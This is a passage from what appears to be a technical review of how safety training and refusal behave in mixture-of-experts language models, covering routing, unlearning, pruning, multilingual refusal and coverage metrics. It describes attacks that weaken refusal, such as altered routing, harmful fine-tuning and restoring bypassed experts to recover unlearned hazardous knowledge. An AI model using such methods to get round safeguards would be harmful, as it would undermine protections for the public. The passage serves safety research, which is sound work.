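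DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts may also have helped, because they run regardless of how an attack changes the choice of routed experts. If supervised fine-tuning put much of the refusal behaviour into the shared experts or attention, changing the routing would leave it mostly intact. Sun and colleagues found some support for this idea when they tested the same model before the additional safety training. Halving the contribution of the routed experts relative to the shared ones reduced the share of safe answers only from 43.4% to 40.2% on one jailbreak benchmark and left it at 70.5% on another, while accuracy on programming problems fell from 42.1% to 16.5%. But a less capable model may also give fewer harmful answers, which could hide a loss of refusal.

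The two tests also used different requests. The altered-routing attack used JailbreakBench, whose harmful requests are plainly worded, and the fine-tuned DeepSeek model refused every plain request on a similar benchmark. Its refusal score was probably far above the threshold, so altered routing would have to lower it a lot to get a harmful answer. The OLMoE test used jailbreaks that drew harmful answers from the original model 53 to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of jailbreak, so a much smaller drop might be enough. The DeepSeek test was harder on the model in another respect, because the attack searched through many routings and the OLMoE test used just one.

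The GRPO result is hard to interpret without a figure for the model before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that GRPO can make a model more vulnerable to altered routing. However, it had barely changed the model's safety scores, and it used a learning rate 20 times lower than supervised fine-tuning, for 90 steps instead of 500. Under Adam, that lets the weights move only about a hundredth as far in total, so the original model might have failed just as often. The sample was also small. A rate of 22.73% is possible only with 22, 44, 66 or 88 requests, if the total was no more than the benchmark's 100.

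Sun and colleagues also trained the router and the experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately. On the jailbreak benchmark where the model started at 43.4% safe answers, training only the router raised that share to 60.2%, and training all the experts raised it to 83.0%. Training only the router therefore made this model safer, unlike in the OLMoE tests, but by less than half as much as training the experts did. On a different benchmark, training only the router lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of safe answers from 88% to 78%.

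The two studies differ in the model, the data, the requests and the way they altered the routing, so both results could be correct. Fine-tuning OLMoE on the larger, mixed dataset and then restoring its original routing would test whether the data explains the different results. If harmlessness still fell by about 40 points, OLMoE's lack of shared experts would become a more likely explanation.

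## Whether dangerous knowledge stays in rarely routed experts

A model can contain knowledge of how to make a poison and still refuse to explain it. Refusal training is meant to change what the model does with its knowledge, and may leave that knowledge in place. Finding dangerous knowledge in an expert that rarely processed safety data therefore does not show that refusal training failed, because the knowledge might have remained even if the expert had processed plenty of that data.

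Some evidence suggests that the ability to write harmful text also depends on partly different weights from the ability to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights linked to harmful answers and then disabled refusal. Versions of Llama and OLMo with more safety training still gave fewer harmful answers than before, but in Mistral-Instruct and a version of OLMo with only supervised fine-tuning, the improvement disappeared once refusal was disabled. The experiment removed individual weights, so it does not show whether whole experts specialize in the same way.

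### What pruning shows about rarely used experts

The most direct evidence that rarely used experts hold something useful comes from pruning, which deletes them. He et al. ranked the experts in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, mainly by how actively the router used them, and kept only the top ones. In some versions every remaining expert ran on every token, and in others the router still chose among them. Performance fell by more than 10% even when they kept the top 75% of experts. They conclude that indispensable knowledge is scattered among the rarely used experts. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and common sense, but not hazardous knowledge.

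However, even the least-used quarter of experts can be selected often. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 32 experts and selects four experts per layer, or 96 per token. If the eight least-used experts in each layer ran half as often as they would with even routing, they would still account for 12 of the 96 selections on an average token. Deleting them would disturb nearly every token, which could lower scores even if the deleted experts stored no facts.

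Deleting only experts that run on, say, one token in 10,000 would be a better test of stored knowledge. It would leave most tokens unaffected, so a lower score in one subject would suggest that the deleted experts held knowledge of that subject.

### Which experts run on hazardous text

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, gives some evidence about hazardous subjects. Much of this research uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives a score of 25%. WMDP also supplies hazardous text to use in unlearning.

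Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of the tokens in WMDP's hazardous text. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared that text with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. In DeepSeek and Qwen models, experts that ran often on the hazardous text often ran relatively little on WikiText.

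This fits the idea that text on dangerous subjects activates experts that ordinary text rarely activates. But an expert that runs on a text does not necessarily store the knowledge in it. It might be responding to technical vocabulary that also appears in harmless biology papers. Measuring how often the same experts run on harmless biology and computing texts would help distinguish these explanations.

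The mismatch in routing has a practical consequence for unlearning. A common method raises the model's loss on text it should forget while keeping the loss low on general text it should retain. As Xie and colleagues show, the gradient for expert i is then

$$-\,p_i^{\text{forget}}\,\bar g_i^{\text{forget}} \;+\; \lambda\, p_i^{\text{retain}}\,\bar g_i^{\text{retain}}$$

Each p is the expert's routing probability on that text, each ḡ is its mean gradient when selected, and λ is the weight on the general text. If λ = 1 and the mean gradients are equal in size, an expert that runs on 40% of the hazardous tokens and 2% of the general ones gets 20 times as much pressure to forget as to retain. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert, but an expert that runs on 10% of the hazardous tokens and 20% of the general ones would then get 40 times as much pressure to retain as to forget.

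Xie and colleagues instead give more weight to general tokens that use the neglected experts, and train only the experts that run unusually often on the hazardous text. On WMDP, their method kept 9% more general ability, in relative terms, than the best alternative with comparable forgetting. This is some evidence that an expert's exposure affects what training does to it, but part of the gain may come from choosing which experts to train.

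### Unlearning that changes the routing

Unlearning can also make the router avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, much as *RASA* argues safety fine-tuning can. Zhuang and colleagues found that as unlearning went on, the experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite selected for hazardous text overlapped less and less with its original selection. This happened even with a frozen router, since changes in earlier layers also affect routing. They argue that the model stops using the experts with the knowledge, while unlearning damages experts that never had it.

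The paper did not directly test whether the original experts stayed intact, but one of its experiments left them all unchanged by training only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE. The model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, still fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about what guessing gives. Its score for general knowledge also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%. Changing the routing can therefore make hazardous knowledge unavailable without erasing it from the experts, but in this case it damaged the model more generally.

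Zhuang and colleagues propose training only the expert most active on the hazardous text, along with its part of the router, and adding a loss that keeps the router selecting that expert. With one unlearning method on Qwen1.5-MoE, this left the general knowledge score at 50.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary unlearning, and the WMDP scores were nearly the same.

The single expert chosen for training contains about 0.06% of the model's parameters, so it is unlikely to hold all of the hazardous knowledge. Training a random expert instead also lowered the WMDP score. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the score fell to 35.1%, compared with 25.4% for the chosen expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the random expert lowered the score slightly more, to 27.2% compared with 28.6%. Changing one expert can evidently stop a model from using knowledge stored elsewhere.

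In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bypassed experts still held usable knowledge. After unlearning, they forced the model to use its original experts on hazardous questions whose routing had changed. This raised the WMDP score from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning, and from 25% to 33% after the single-expert method. With their own method, which limits changes to the router so that general text keeps its original experts, the score rose only from 24% to 27%.

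This is the best evidence that unlearning can leave hazardous knowledge in experts that the router has stopped using. But some of the recovered knowledge may be in attention or in later layers, which may need the original experts only to supply suitable inputs. Adding five example questions to the prompt also recovered knowledge, without restoring the routing. With those examples, the model that had gone through ordinary unlearning scored 38% on the cybersecurity questions.

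The router selected these experts for hazardous text before unlearning and moved away from them during it, so they may not have been rarely routed before then. The result shows that training can leave knowledge in bypassed experts, but not that knowledge collects in experts that were always idle.

### Moving knowledge into experts that developers can delete

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to put hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can delete before releasing a model. Their method, REX, first finds the eight experts in each layer whose use rises most on hazardous text compared with general text. It copies them as new experts and scales down the originals to weaken the hazardous knowledge they hold. Training then follows different rules for each kind of text.

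| Training text | New experts | Original routed experts | Router | Attention, shared experts and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Updated | Can run, but get no updates | Updated | Frozen |
| General | Cannot run | Updated | Updated | Frozen |

REX blocks the new experts on general text by setting their router scores to minus infinity before top-k selection, so the original experts must process that text without them. Because hazardous text no longer updates the original experts, their hazardous knowledge should fade as they train on other material.

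REX also trains the router to separate hazardous text from general text. One loss term increases the new experts' share of the router's weight on hazardous tokens and limits it on general ones. Another penalises a new expert whose score on a general token comes too close to the cutoff for selection. After this training, the new experts' share of the router's weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

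The developer then deletes the new experts and runs a cleanup called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text in a random direction while keeping those for general text close to their previous values. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions, where a lower score means less hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Original | After deletion | After deletion and cleanup | Cleaned model after fine-tuning |
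|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

Deletion alone left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 kept about two thirds of the points they had originally scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemma kept more than four fifths. Even training designed to concentrate hazardous knowledge in a few experts therefore left much of it elsewhere, and ordinary pre-training seems unlikely to concentrate it more.

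In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. General knowledge scores were about the same in both cases.

Jin and colleagues report a larger effect after the cleanup, when putting the new experts back raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that these experts store the knowledge. But the cleanup changed experts in only a few early layers, so restoring the new experts may also let hazardous text bypass the altered weights and reach knowledge that later layers still hold. Before the cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% without the new experts, which suggests that the rest of the network held much of the knowledge.

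The method also reduced some general abilities. In the biology tests, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points compared with the original models. Biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the loss. In the cybersecurity tests, MMLU scores fell by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, but Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

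Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. When they fine-tuned a model after deleting its new experts, much of the hazardous biology knowledge returned (last column of the table). This case is the relevant one for an open model, because people who download it can fine-tune it but do not have the deleted experts.

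The results were better when the developer fine-tuned the model before deleting the new experts. The final biology scores were 42.8% for Qwen3.5, 55.0% for Intern-S2 and 41.3% for Gemma. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends related tokens to the new experts, so deleting those experts also removes most of what the model learned from those tokens.

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the model without its new experts returned the biology score almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. In Gemma and all three cybersecurity tests, the score stayed below that level. This suggests ordinary fine-tuning can undo the cleanup but does not easily restore what deletion removed. Training directly on hazardous biology text might recover more.

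These scores measure knowledge, not refusal. A model that scores 30% on WMDP may try to answer every harmful request that a model scoring 80% refuses, but get the details wrong.

### Refusal after pruning

Pruning for efficiency could test how low-exposure experts affect refusal. Deleting them should make the model refuse more often if they push it towards compliance, and less often if they contribute to refusal.

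Pruning studies seldom check whether dangerous knowledge stays in rarely routed experts. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) tested pruned models for gender bias, truthfulness and moral reasoning, and the scores stayed broadly stable. It notes that most earlier pruning work had no such tests. But a model could do well on all three and still give instructions for making a weapon.

Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues as evidence that permanently compressing mixture-of-experts models can make them less safe. This result is relevant to safety training only if the study also compares how much safety training the deleted and kept experts received. Otherwise, the loss of safety could come from damage to experts that were used heavily during safety training.

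In their own experiments, Potraghloo and colleagues skipped experts while the model ran, without permanently deleting any. One method, ACE, skips a selected expert when estimates based on its weights and the weight the router gives it suggest that it will contribute little. When ACE was set to skip about half of the selections, the share of harmful answers under a jailbreak rose from 36.4% to 57.4% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 15.0% to 27.9% in OLMoE.

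The skipped contributions must therefore have helped these models refuse, at least in combination. This is a reason to doubt that little-used parts of a network mostly push towards compliance. But the experts that ACE skips may not be low-exposure. Only a test that deletes experts according to their exposure could settle this.

The same study shows that refusal can weaken while knowledge stays almost the same. Running Qwen1.5-MoE with three of its four selected experts made it much less likely to refuse the jailbreak, but lowered its MMLU score by no more than 1.8 points. A compressed 4-bit version of the model lost more accuracy, yet its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.5 points. A developer who tests only a pruned model's knowledge could easily miss a change in which requests it refuses.

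### What a knowledgeable low-exposure expert could do

If a low-exposure expert holds details about a toxin, those details won't appear in the answer when the rest of the network produces a refusal. But if a jailbreak has already led the model to comply, the expert could make the answer more accurate and so more dangerous. The expert might therefore mainly affect how much harm a harmful answer could do, and have little effect on how often the model gives one. A harmlessness rate would mostly fail to capture this, because it counts vague and precise harmful answers equally.

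This remains an inference, because none of these studies measured both how much safety data individual experts processed in training and what hazardous knowledge they hold. The routing results make it plausible that some experts with such knowledge seldom run on general text, though they may still run often on safety data. Because so much hazardous knowledge remained after REX's new experts were deleted, a model could probably give a dangerous answer without using any expert that processed little safety data.

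## Which requests use experts that safety data did not

Low-exposure experts matter in practice only if harmful requests use them more often than the safety data did. Few developers publish their safety data, so researchers have instead compared how models route harmful and harmless prompts, or prompts that differ in subject, format or language.

### Harmful and harmless prompts

Siddiky and colleagues recorded which experts five models used on 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. For each set of prompts, they listed the ten experts in the whole model that ran most often. The two lists shared four to seven experts, depending on the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, they shared seven, while two random lists of ten would almost never share even one.

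They also compared the full distributions. Let P be the distribution of selections over all of a model's experts on harmful prompts, Q the distribution on harmless ones, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no experts in common. The five models had values from 0.0074 to 0.0408, so their routing on the two sets was very similar overall.

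Routing was somewhat more concentrated for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Siddiky and colleagues counted how many of the most-used experts accounted for 90% of the selections. The count was lower for harmful prompts in all five models, by about 5 of 256 experts in Mixtral and 75 of 1,024 in OLMoE. They also calculated the effective number of experts per layer, which is e raised to the entropy of the routing. In OLMoE, this number can range from 1, when a prompt uses only one expert, to 64, when it uses all of them equally. It averaged 40.7 for harmless prompts and 38.9 for harmful ones. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the two averages were almost the same.

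The choice of prompts may explain some of this concentration. AdvBench requests are short and similarly worded, so they might use fewer experts even if harmfulness had no effect on routing. But safety data that resembles AdvBench would train fewer experts for the same reason.

### Why average overlap says little about the least-used experts

All of these measures depend mainly on frequently selected experts. A list of ten experts leaves out the other 6,134 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 90% count leaves out the experts that account for the last 10% of selections, which probably include most of the low-exposure ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence includes every expert, but a rarely selected expert barely affects it.

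Suppose a new kind of harmful request sends 1% of its selections to experts that the safety data never used, and distributes the other 99% exactly as the safety data did. An expert with a share q of selections on the new requests and zero on the safety data adds q/2 to the divergence, so the total is about 0.005. That is lower than any value Siddiky and colleagues measured. Yet OLMoE makes 128 selections for each token, so the average token would use 1.28 experts that safety training never reached. With a divergence of 0.04, that average could be as high as about ten.

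The comparison is also between harmful and harmless prompts, while the coverage hypothesis is about safety data and later harmful requests. If harmful prompts mostly go to the same heavily used experts as harmless ones, safety data will reach those experts often. But a later request may differ from the safety data in subject, format or language, and any of these differences can change which experts it uses.

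### Subject and format

Programming problems use very different experts from typical safety data. Sun and colleagues compared the experts most used on a mixture of safety data and general instructions with those most used on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Fewer than 7% were in both groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts most used for programming and those most used for StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, overlapped by less than 3%. These percentages depend on the size of the groups, since two random groups that each contain 5% of the experts would share about 5% of their members. Still, they are far lower than the overlap of roughly 40% to 70% that Siddiky and colleagues found between two sets of prompts from safety datasets.

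A harmful request can also be written as a programming task. Strata, a benchmark that includes such jailbreaks, shares more experts with HumanEval than StrongREJECT does. If missed experts cause unsafe answers, ordinary safety training should help less on Strata than on other jailbreaks. This happened in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where supervised fine-tuning raised the share of safe answers by nearly 20 points on the jailbreak benchmark described earlier but only from 88.0% to 88.5% on Strata. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the same training raised the Strata score from 70.5% to 92.0%. GRPO raised Qwen3's Strata score to 96.0% and lowered DeepSeek's to 64.0%. Low overlap with the safety data therefore poorly predicts whether safety training will help.

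After training with MESA, which spreads safety training over a selected set of experts, the overlap between the experts used for HumanEval and those used for Strata rose to as much as 23% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that programming experts had learned to handle harmful requests safely. The model gave safe answers to 95% of the Strata requests, but the overlap doesn't show that the shared experts made the answers safe. It shows only that they ran on both kinds of text.

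Routing depends on subject more in some models than in others. The experts that Zhou and colleagues linked to one domain received a larger share of the routing on that domain than on the others. The difference was 26.01 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, between 19 and 21 points in Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, 13.51 in OLMoE and only 3.65 in Qwen1.5-MoE. If safety data left out some subjects, experts would therefore be exposed to it more unevenly in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in Qwen1.5-MoE.

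A request's format affects which neurons are most important, even when the subject stays the same. For each kind of content, Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for tasks that require a written answer. On average, the two sets shared 35% of their neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Some of this difference may arise within experts rather than from routing, since the importance score reflects both. Either way, safety data made up only of direct questions could give little training to some of the neurons important for other formats.

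As noted earlier, routing depends much more on a request's topic than on whether the model refuses it. *RARE* (2026) found the same pattern for types of task. Translation tasks, programming tasks and harmful requests formed separate groups by routing, and the first two stayed in their groups even when the prompt made the model refuse. A harmful request presented as a translation exercise would therefore probably use many of the translation experts, which typical safety data might rarely train.

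### Language

Language changes routing more than subject does. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same sentences through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. For each layer, they averaged the router's weights over a sentence and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the English version, adjusted for how concentrated the routing was. Routing generally differed from English most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, followed this pattern only for languages it could partly understand, such as French and Chinese.

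In the middle layers, routing was more similar to English for languages in which the model scored higher on reading comprehension. The correlation between these scores and routing divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and weaker in GPT-OSS, at −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, in which all the models had very poor comprehension, routing stayed far from English throughout the network.

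Medical and mathematical text showed the opposite pattern, differing most from general text in the middle layers. If the model understands Bengali well, a Bengali request about explosives should therefore use many of the same subject experts as an English one, but different experts near the start and end of the network. English safety data could train the subject experts without training the ones used for Bengali.

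A modest number of safety examples in Bengali might be enough to train the missed experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that in the last layers, tokens in the same non-English language tend to go to the same few experts, so those experts could process many of the examples' tokens.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, showed that some of these experts are essential for the languages they run on. They measured how often each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on ten languages, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the total. Swahili and Bengali had more exclusive experts than German, French or Japanese. The table gives the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems in each of four languages when the researchers switched off that language's exclusive experts.

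| Language | All experts on | Early layers off | Middle layers off | Late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

The Swahili experts in the early and late layers are good candidates for low-exposure experts that users' requests depend on. The model cannot work properly in Swahili without these experts, and they will process little of the safety data if it is mostly in English and Chinese. However, Chen and colleagues did not test refusal, and the model's developers may have included Swahili in their safety data.

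### Refusal in other languages

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested refusal by language. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They examined the causes in more detail in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. For each layer and language, they identified the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. In layer 11, about halfway through the network, the English list shared five to seven experts with the list for each Indian language. In the last layer, it shared at most two.

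Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this separation could explain why refusal fails in some languages. Their explanation is the closest match to the coverage hypothesis in any test of refusal, because English safety data would mainly train the late experts that English uses. But the overlap in the last layer was about what we would expect by chance. That could mean each language has its own harm-related experts, or that expert use in this layer is so weakly related to harm that the lists are mostly noise.

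Their other experiments favour a different explanation, that the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts is too weak in the Indian languages to trigger a refusal. Halfway through the network, harmful and harmless prompts differed along nearly the same direction in every language, but the difference was 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, compared with 37 in English. The researchers then strengthened this signal at every step of generation, without changing any expert. The model refused 65% of the harmful prompts that it had previously answered in the Indian languages, compared with about 13% when they added a random signal of the same size. In most of these cases, the late experts did not prevent a refusal once the signal was strong enough. Part of the push towards refusal in the last layer also came from the shared expert, which runs on every token in every language.

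Dense models have the same weakness. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three dense models in 23 languages, grouped by how common each is on the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least common, which included Swahili and Burmese. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the least common languages, so they were still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

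The internal cause also looks similar. In the dense models, a direction learned from common languages still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the rare languages, but the harmful requests scored lower on it. Adding more of that direction restored many refusals. A weak harm signal can therefore cause these failures even in models that have no router and whose feed-forward weights are all updated by safety training.

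The languages covered by the safety data matter in dense models too. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained the dense model Qwen3-8B on safety data in widely used languages only. The model still gave harmful answers to 23.39% of the requests in one multilingual jailbreak benchmark. The paper concludes that safety training in these languages does not transfer reliably to other languages without examples in them.

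Mixture-of-experts models could still have a larger gap than dense ones, but these results cannot show whether they do, because the studies used different languages, prompts and ways of judging refusal. The gap was 21 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the dense models, it was 9 points for the middle group of languages and 44 for the least common. A fairer test would train a sparse and a dense model on the same pre-training data and English safety data, then compare how much less often each refuses in other languages. Only a larger drop in the sparse model would be evidence that safety training missed some experts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that testing whether uneven language coverage causes such gaps requires knowing how much of the training data was in each language.

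### Routing that changes after safety training

A request can also reach different experts because someone changed the model after safety training. Researchers have measured more harmful answers after further fine-tuning and after reducing the number of experts used per token. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, also changes routing, but there is no comparable evidence that these routing changes make models less safe.

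Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied the effect of fine-tuning. They define safety routing drift on a harmful request x as

$$d(x) = D_{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(r_{\text{aligned}}(x)) \,\big\|\, \text{softmax}(r_{\text{tuned}}(x))\big)$$

where each r is the router's list of scores at the last token of the request, before and after fine-tuning. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, drift increased as training went on, even when the data was harmless. Harmful answers increased along with it. Both effects were larger when the data included harmful examples, and in OLMoE, drift was largest in the upper layers.

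This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes harmful answers, because almost anything that grows during fine-tuning would correlate with them. Kim and colleagues therefore also tried to prevent the drift. Their method, SafeMoE, periodically interrupts fine-tuning to train the model to route 100 harmful instructions as it did before fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama Guard 4. The researchers fine-tuned the first three models on a summarisation task with some harmful examples mixed in, and the others on harmful examples alone.

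| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

SafeMoE clearly preserves refusal, but it may not do so through routing alone. The router computes its scores from the model's internal representation of a request, so training the model to keep its old scores on harmful requests also encourages it to keep its old representation of them. That representation could support refusal whichever experts run. A cleaner test would restore the original routing after ordinary fine-tuning, as in the OLMoE tests described earlier. If the refusals returned, the change in routing would have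 caused their loss.

Drift also does not show that requests moved to low-exposure experts, because moving routing weight from one well-trained expert to another can produce as much drift as moving it to an expert that never processed safety data. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in dense models, which have no routing, so some of the harmful answers would probably have appeared without drift.

Lowering k, the number of experts per token, is more directly linked to harmful answers. As described earlier, Potraghloo and colleagues found that keeping about two thirds of the selected experts made three models less safe under a jailbreak and two models safer. With half of the experts, OLMoE's rate of harmful answers rose by 36 points. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, a lower k only removes experts, but this changes the layer's output, so later routers may choose different experts. The earlier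 finding that lost router weight explained much of the harm suggests that these new choices were not the main cause. Raising k would be a more relevant test, because it adds experts that the router ranked too low to run during safety training.

Quantisation changes routing because many choices are close. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median gap between the router's scores for the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring rejected one was 0.047 to 0.078. After the softmax, a gap of that size makes the rejected expert's weight only about 5 to 8% lower. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that storing OLMoE's weights in 4 bits replaced an average of 0.53 experts out of the eight selected.

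Most of these replacements don't seem to harm general quality. When Sakthivel and colleagues forced the full-precision model to use the quantised model's routing, the loss in quality was only 2.7% of the loss from quantisation itself. But *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports significant losses from the same kind of test on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Both tests measured how well the models predict text, and neither measured refusal. The 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE mentioned earlier gave fewer harmful answers than the original, but Potraghloo and colleagues did not isolate the effect of its routing.

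Quantisation is also unlikely to send a request to an expert that safety training missed completely. It mostly swaps experts that are close to the selection cutoff, and an expert that narrowly misses selection on one token will often be selected on similar ones. If the request resembles the safety data, the replacement expert has probably processed some of that data. If the request is in a language or format that the safety data lacked, both the original expert and its replacement may have had little safety training.

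## How to measure the coverage of safety training

None of the studies described so far measured how refusal varies with the amount of safety data a model's experts processed. Researchers could fill this gap by measuring each expert's exposure to safety data, the change in its weights, refusal when low-exposure experts contribute, the effect of restoring earlier versions of experts, and the difference between two training runs. Except where a source is cited, the designs below are inferred from the evidence, and nobody is known to have tried them on refusal.

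### Exposure and coverage

While the model trains, the developer's software can keep a counter for each expert and add one whenever the router selects that expert for a token of safety data. With D as the tokens of safety data and S(x) as the set of experts selected for token x, the plain and weighted counts for expert i are

$$n_i = \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{i \in S(x)\}, \qquad w_i = \sum_{x \in D} g_i(x)$$

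The plain count n_i is the expert's exposure, and the weighted count w_i is the sum of the weights the router gives that expert. If two experts each run on 1,000 tokens with average weights of 0.20 and 0.04, both have an exposure of 1,000, but their weighted counts are 200 and 40.

*Router Drift Control* shows that the size of the gradient is proportional to the router's weight, so the weighted count follows the gradient. The plain count may better predict how far the parameters move under Adam, so researchers should calculate both. Weighted counts are hard to compare between models because OLMoE's selected router weights sum to less than 1, while *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplying the selected weights by 2.5.

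Coverage at a minimum of m tokens is the share of the model's N routed experts whose exposure exceeds m:

$$C(m) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{n_i > m\}$$

Measuring coverage with a single minimum level of use can mislead. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* recorded which experts one model used on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. In every layer, at most one expert never ran. If every expert that ran at least once counted as covered, coverage would have been almost 100%, even though the less-used half of the experts handled only 11.2% of the routing on the Wikipedia text.

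Coverage also counts every expert equally, however often harmful requests use it. A second version weights each expert by q_i, its share of all selections on a fixed set of held-out harmful requests:

$$C_{\text{use}}(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \, \mathbf{1}\{n_i > m\}$$

The table shows how the two versions might look for one training run. The numbers are invented.

| Minimum number of safety tokens | Coverage of experts | Coverage weighted by use on new harmful requests |
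|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 80% |

A developer could truthfully report 99.6% or 70% coverage for this run, depending on the minimum used. Nobody knows which minimum matters for refusal, so a useful report would give the whole range.

The counts also depend on which tokens they include. Because an expert's tokens tend to cluster in a few examples, researchers should count distinct examples too. They should count requests and responses separately if only the response tokens contribute directly to the loss. Some safety datasets also contain a lot of harmless material. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items that includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and both refusals and helpful answers. A count over the whole set would treat an expert as covered even if it ran only on the harmless items.

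The most reliable counts come from logging the routing during training. Running the safety data through the finished model gives the right counts only if training barely changed the routing. In Instella's preference training, the top-ranked expert changed for 5% of tokens when Liu and colleagues switched off load balancing, and for 54% when they left it on. A recount would therefore be roughly right without load balancing but badly wrong with it. Logging need not be difficult, since Instella's reinforcement learning software already records which experts run as the model writes each answer, so that training can use the same ones.

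Exposure cannot show what an expert learned, or whether it needed correcting in the first place.

### Weight change compared with a harmless control

To find out whether low-exposure experts keep their earlier weights, researchers could train two copies of the same checkpoint. One copy trains on safety data and the other on equally many harmless examples, with the same learning rate and number of steps. Two quantities are then useful for each expert:

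$$d_i = \frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{safety}} - W_i^{\text{start}} \rVert}{\lVert W_i^{\text{start}} \rVert}, \qquad e_i = \frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{safety}} - W_i^{\text{control}} \rVert}{\lVert W_i^{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

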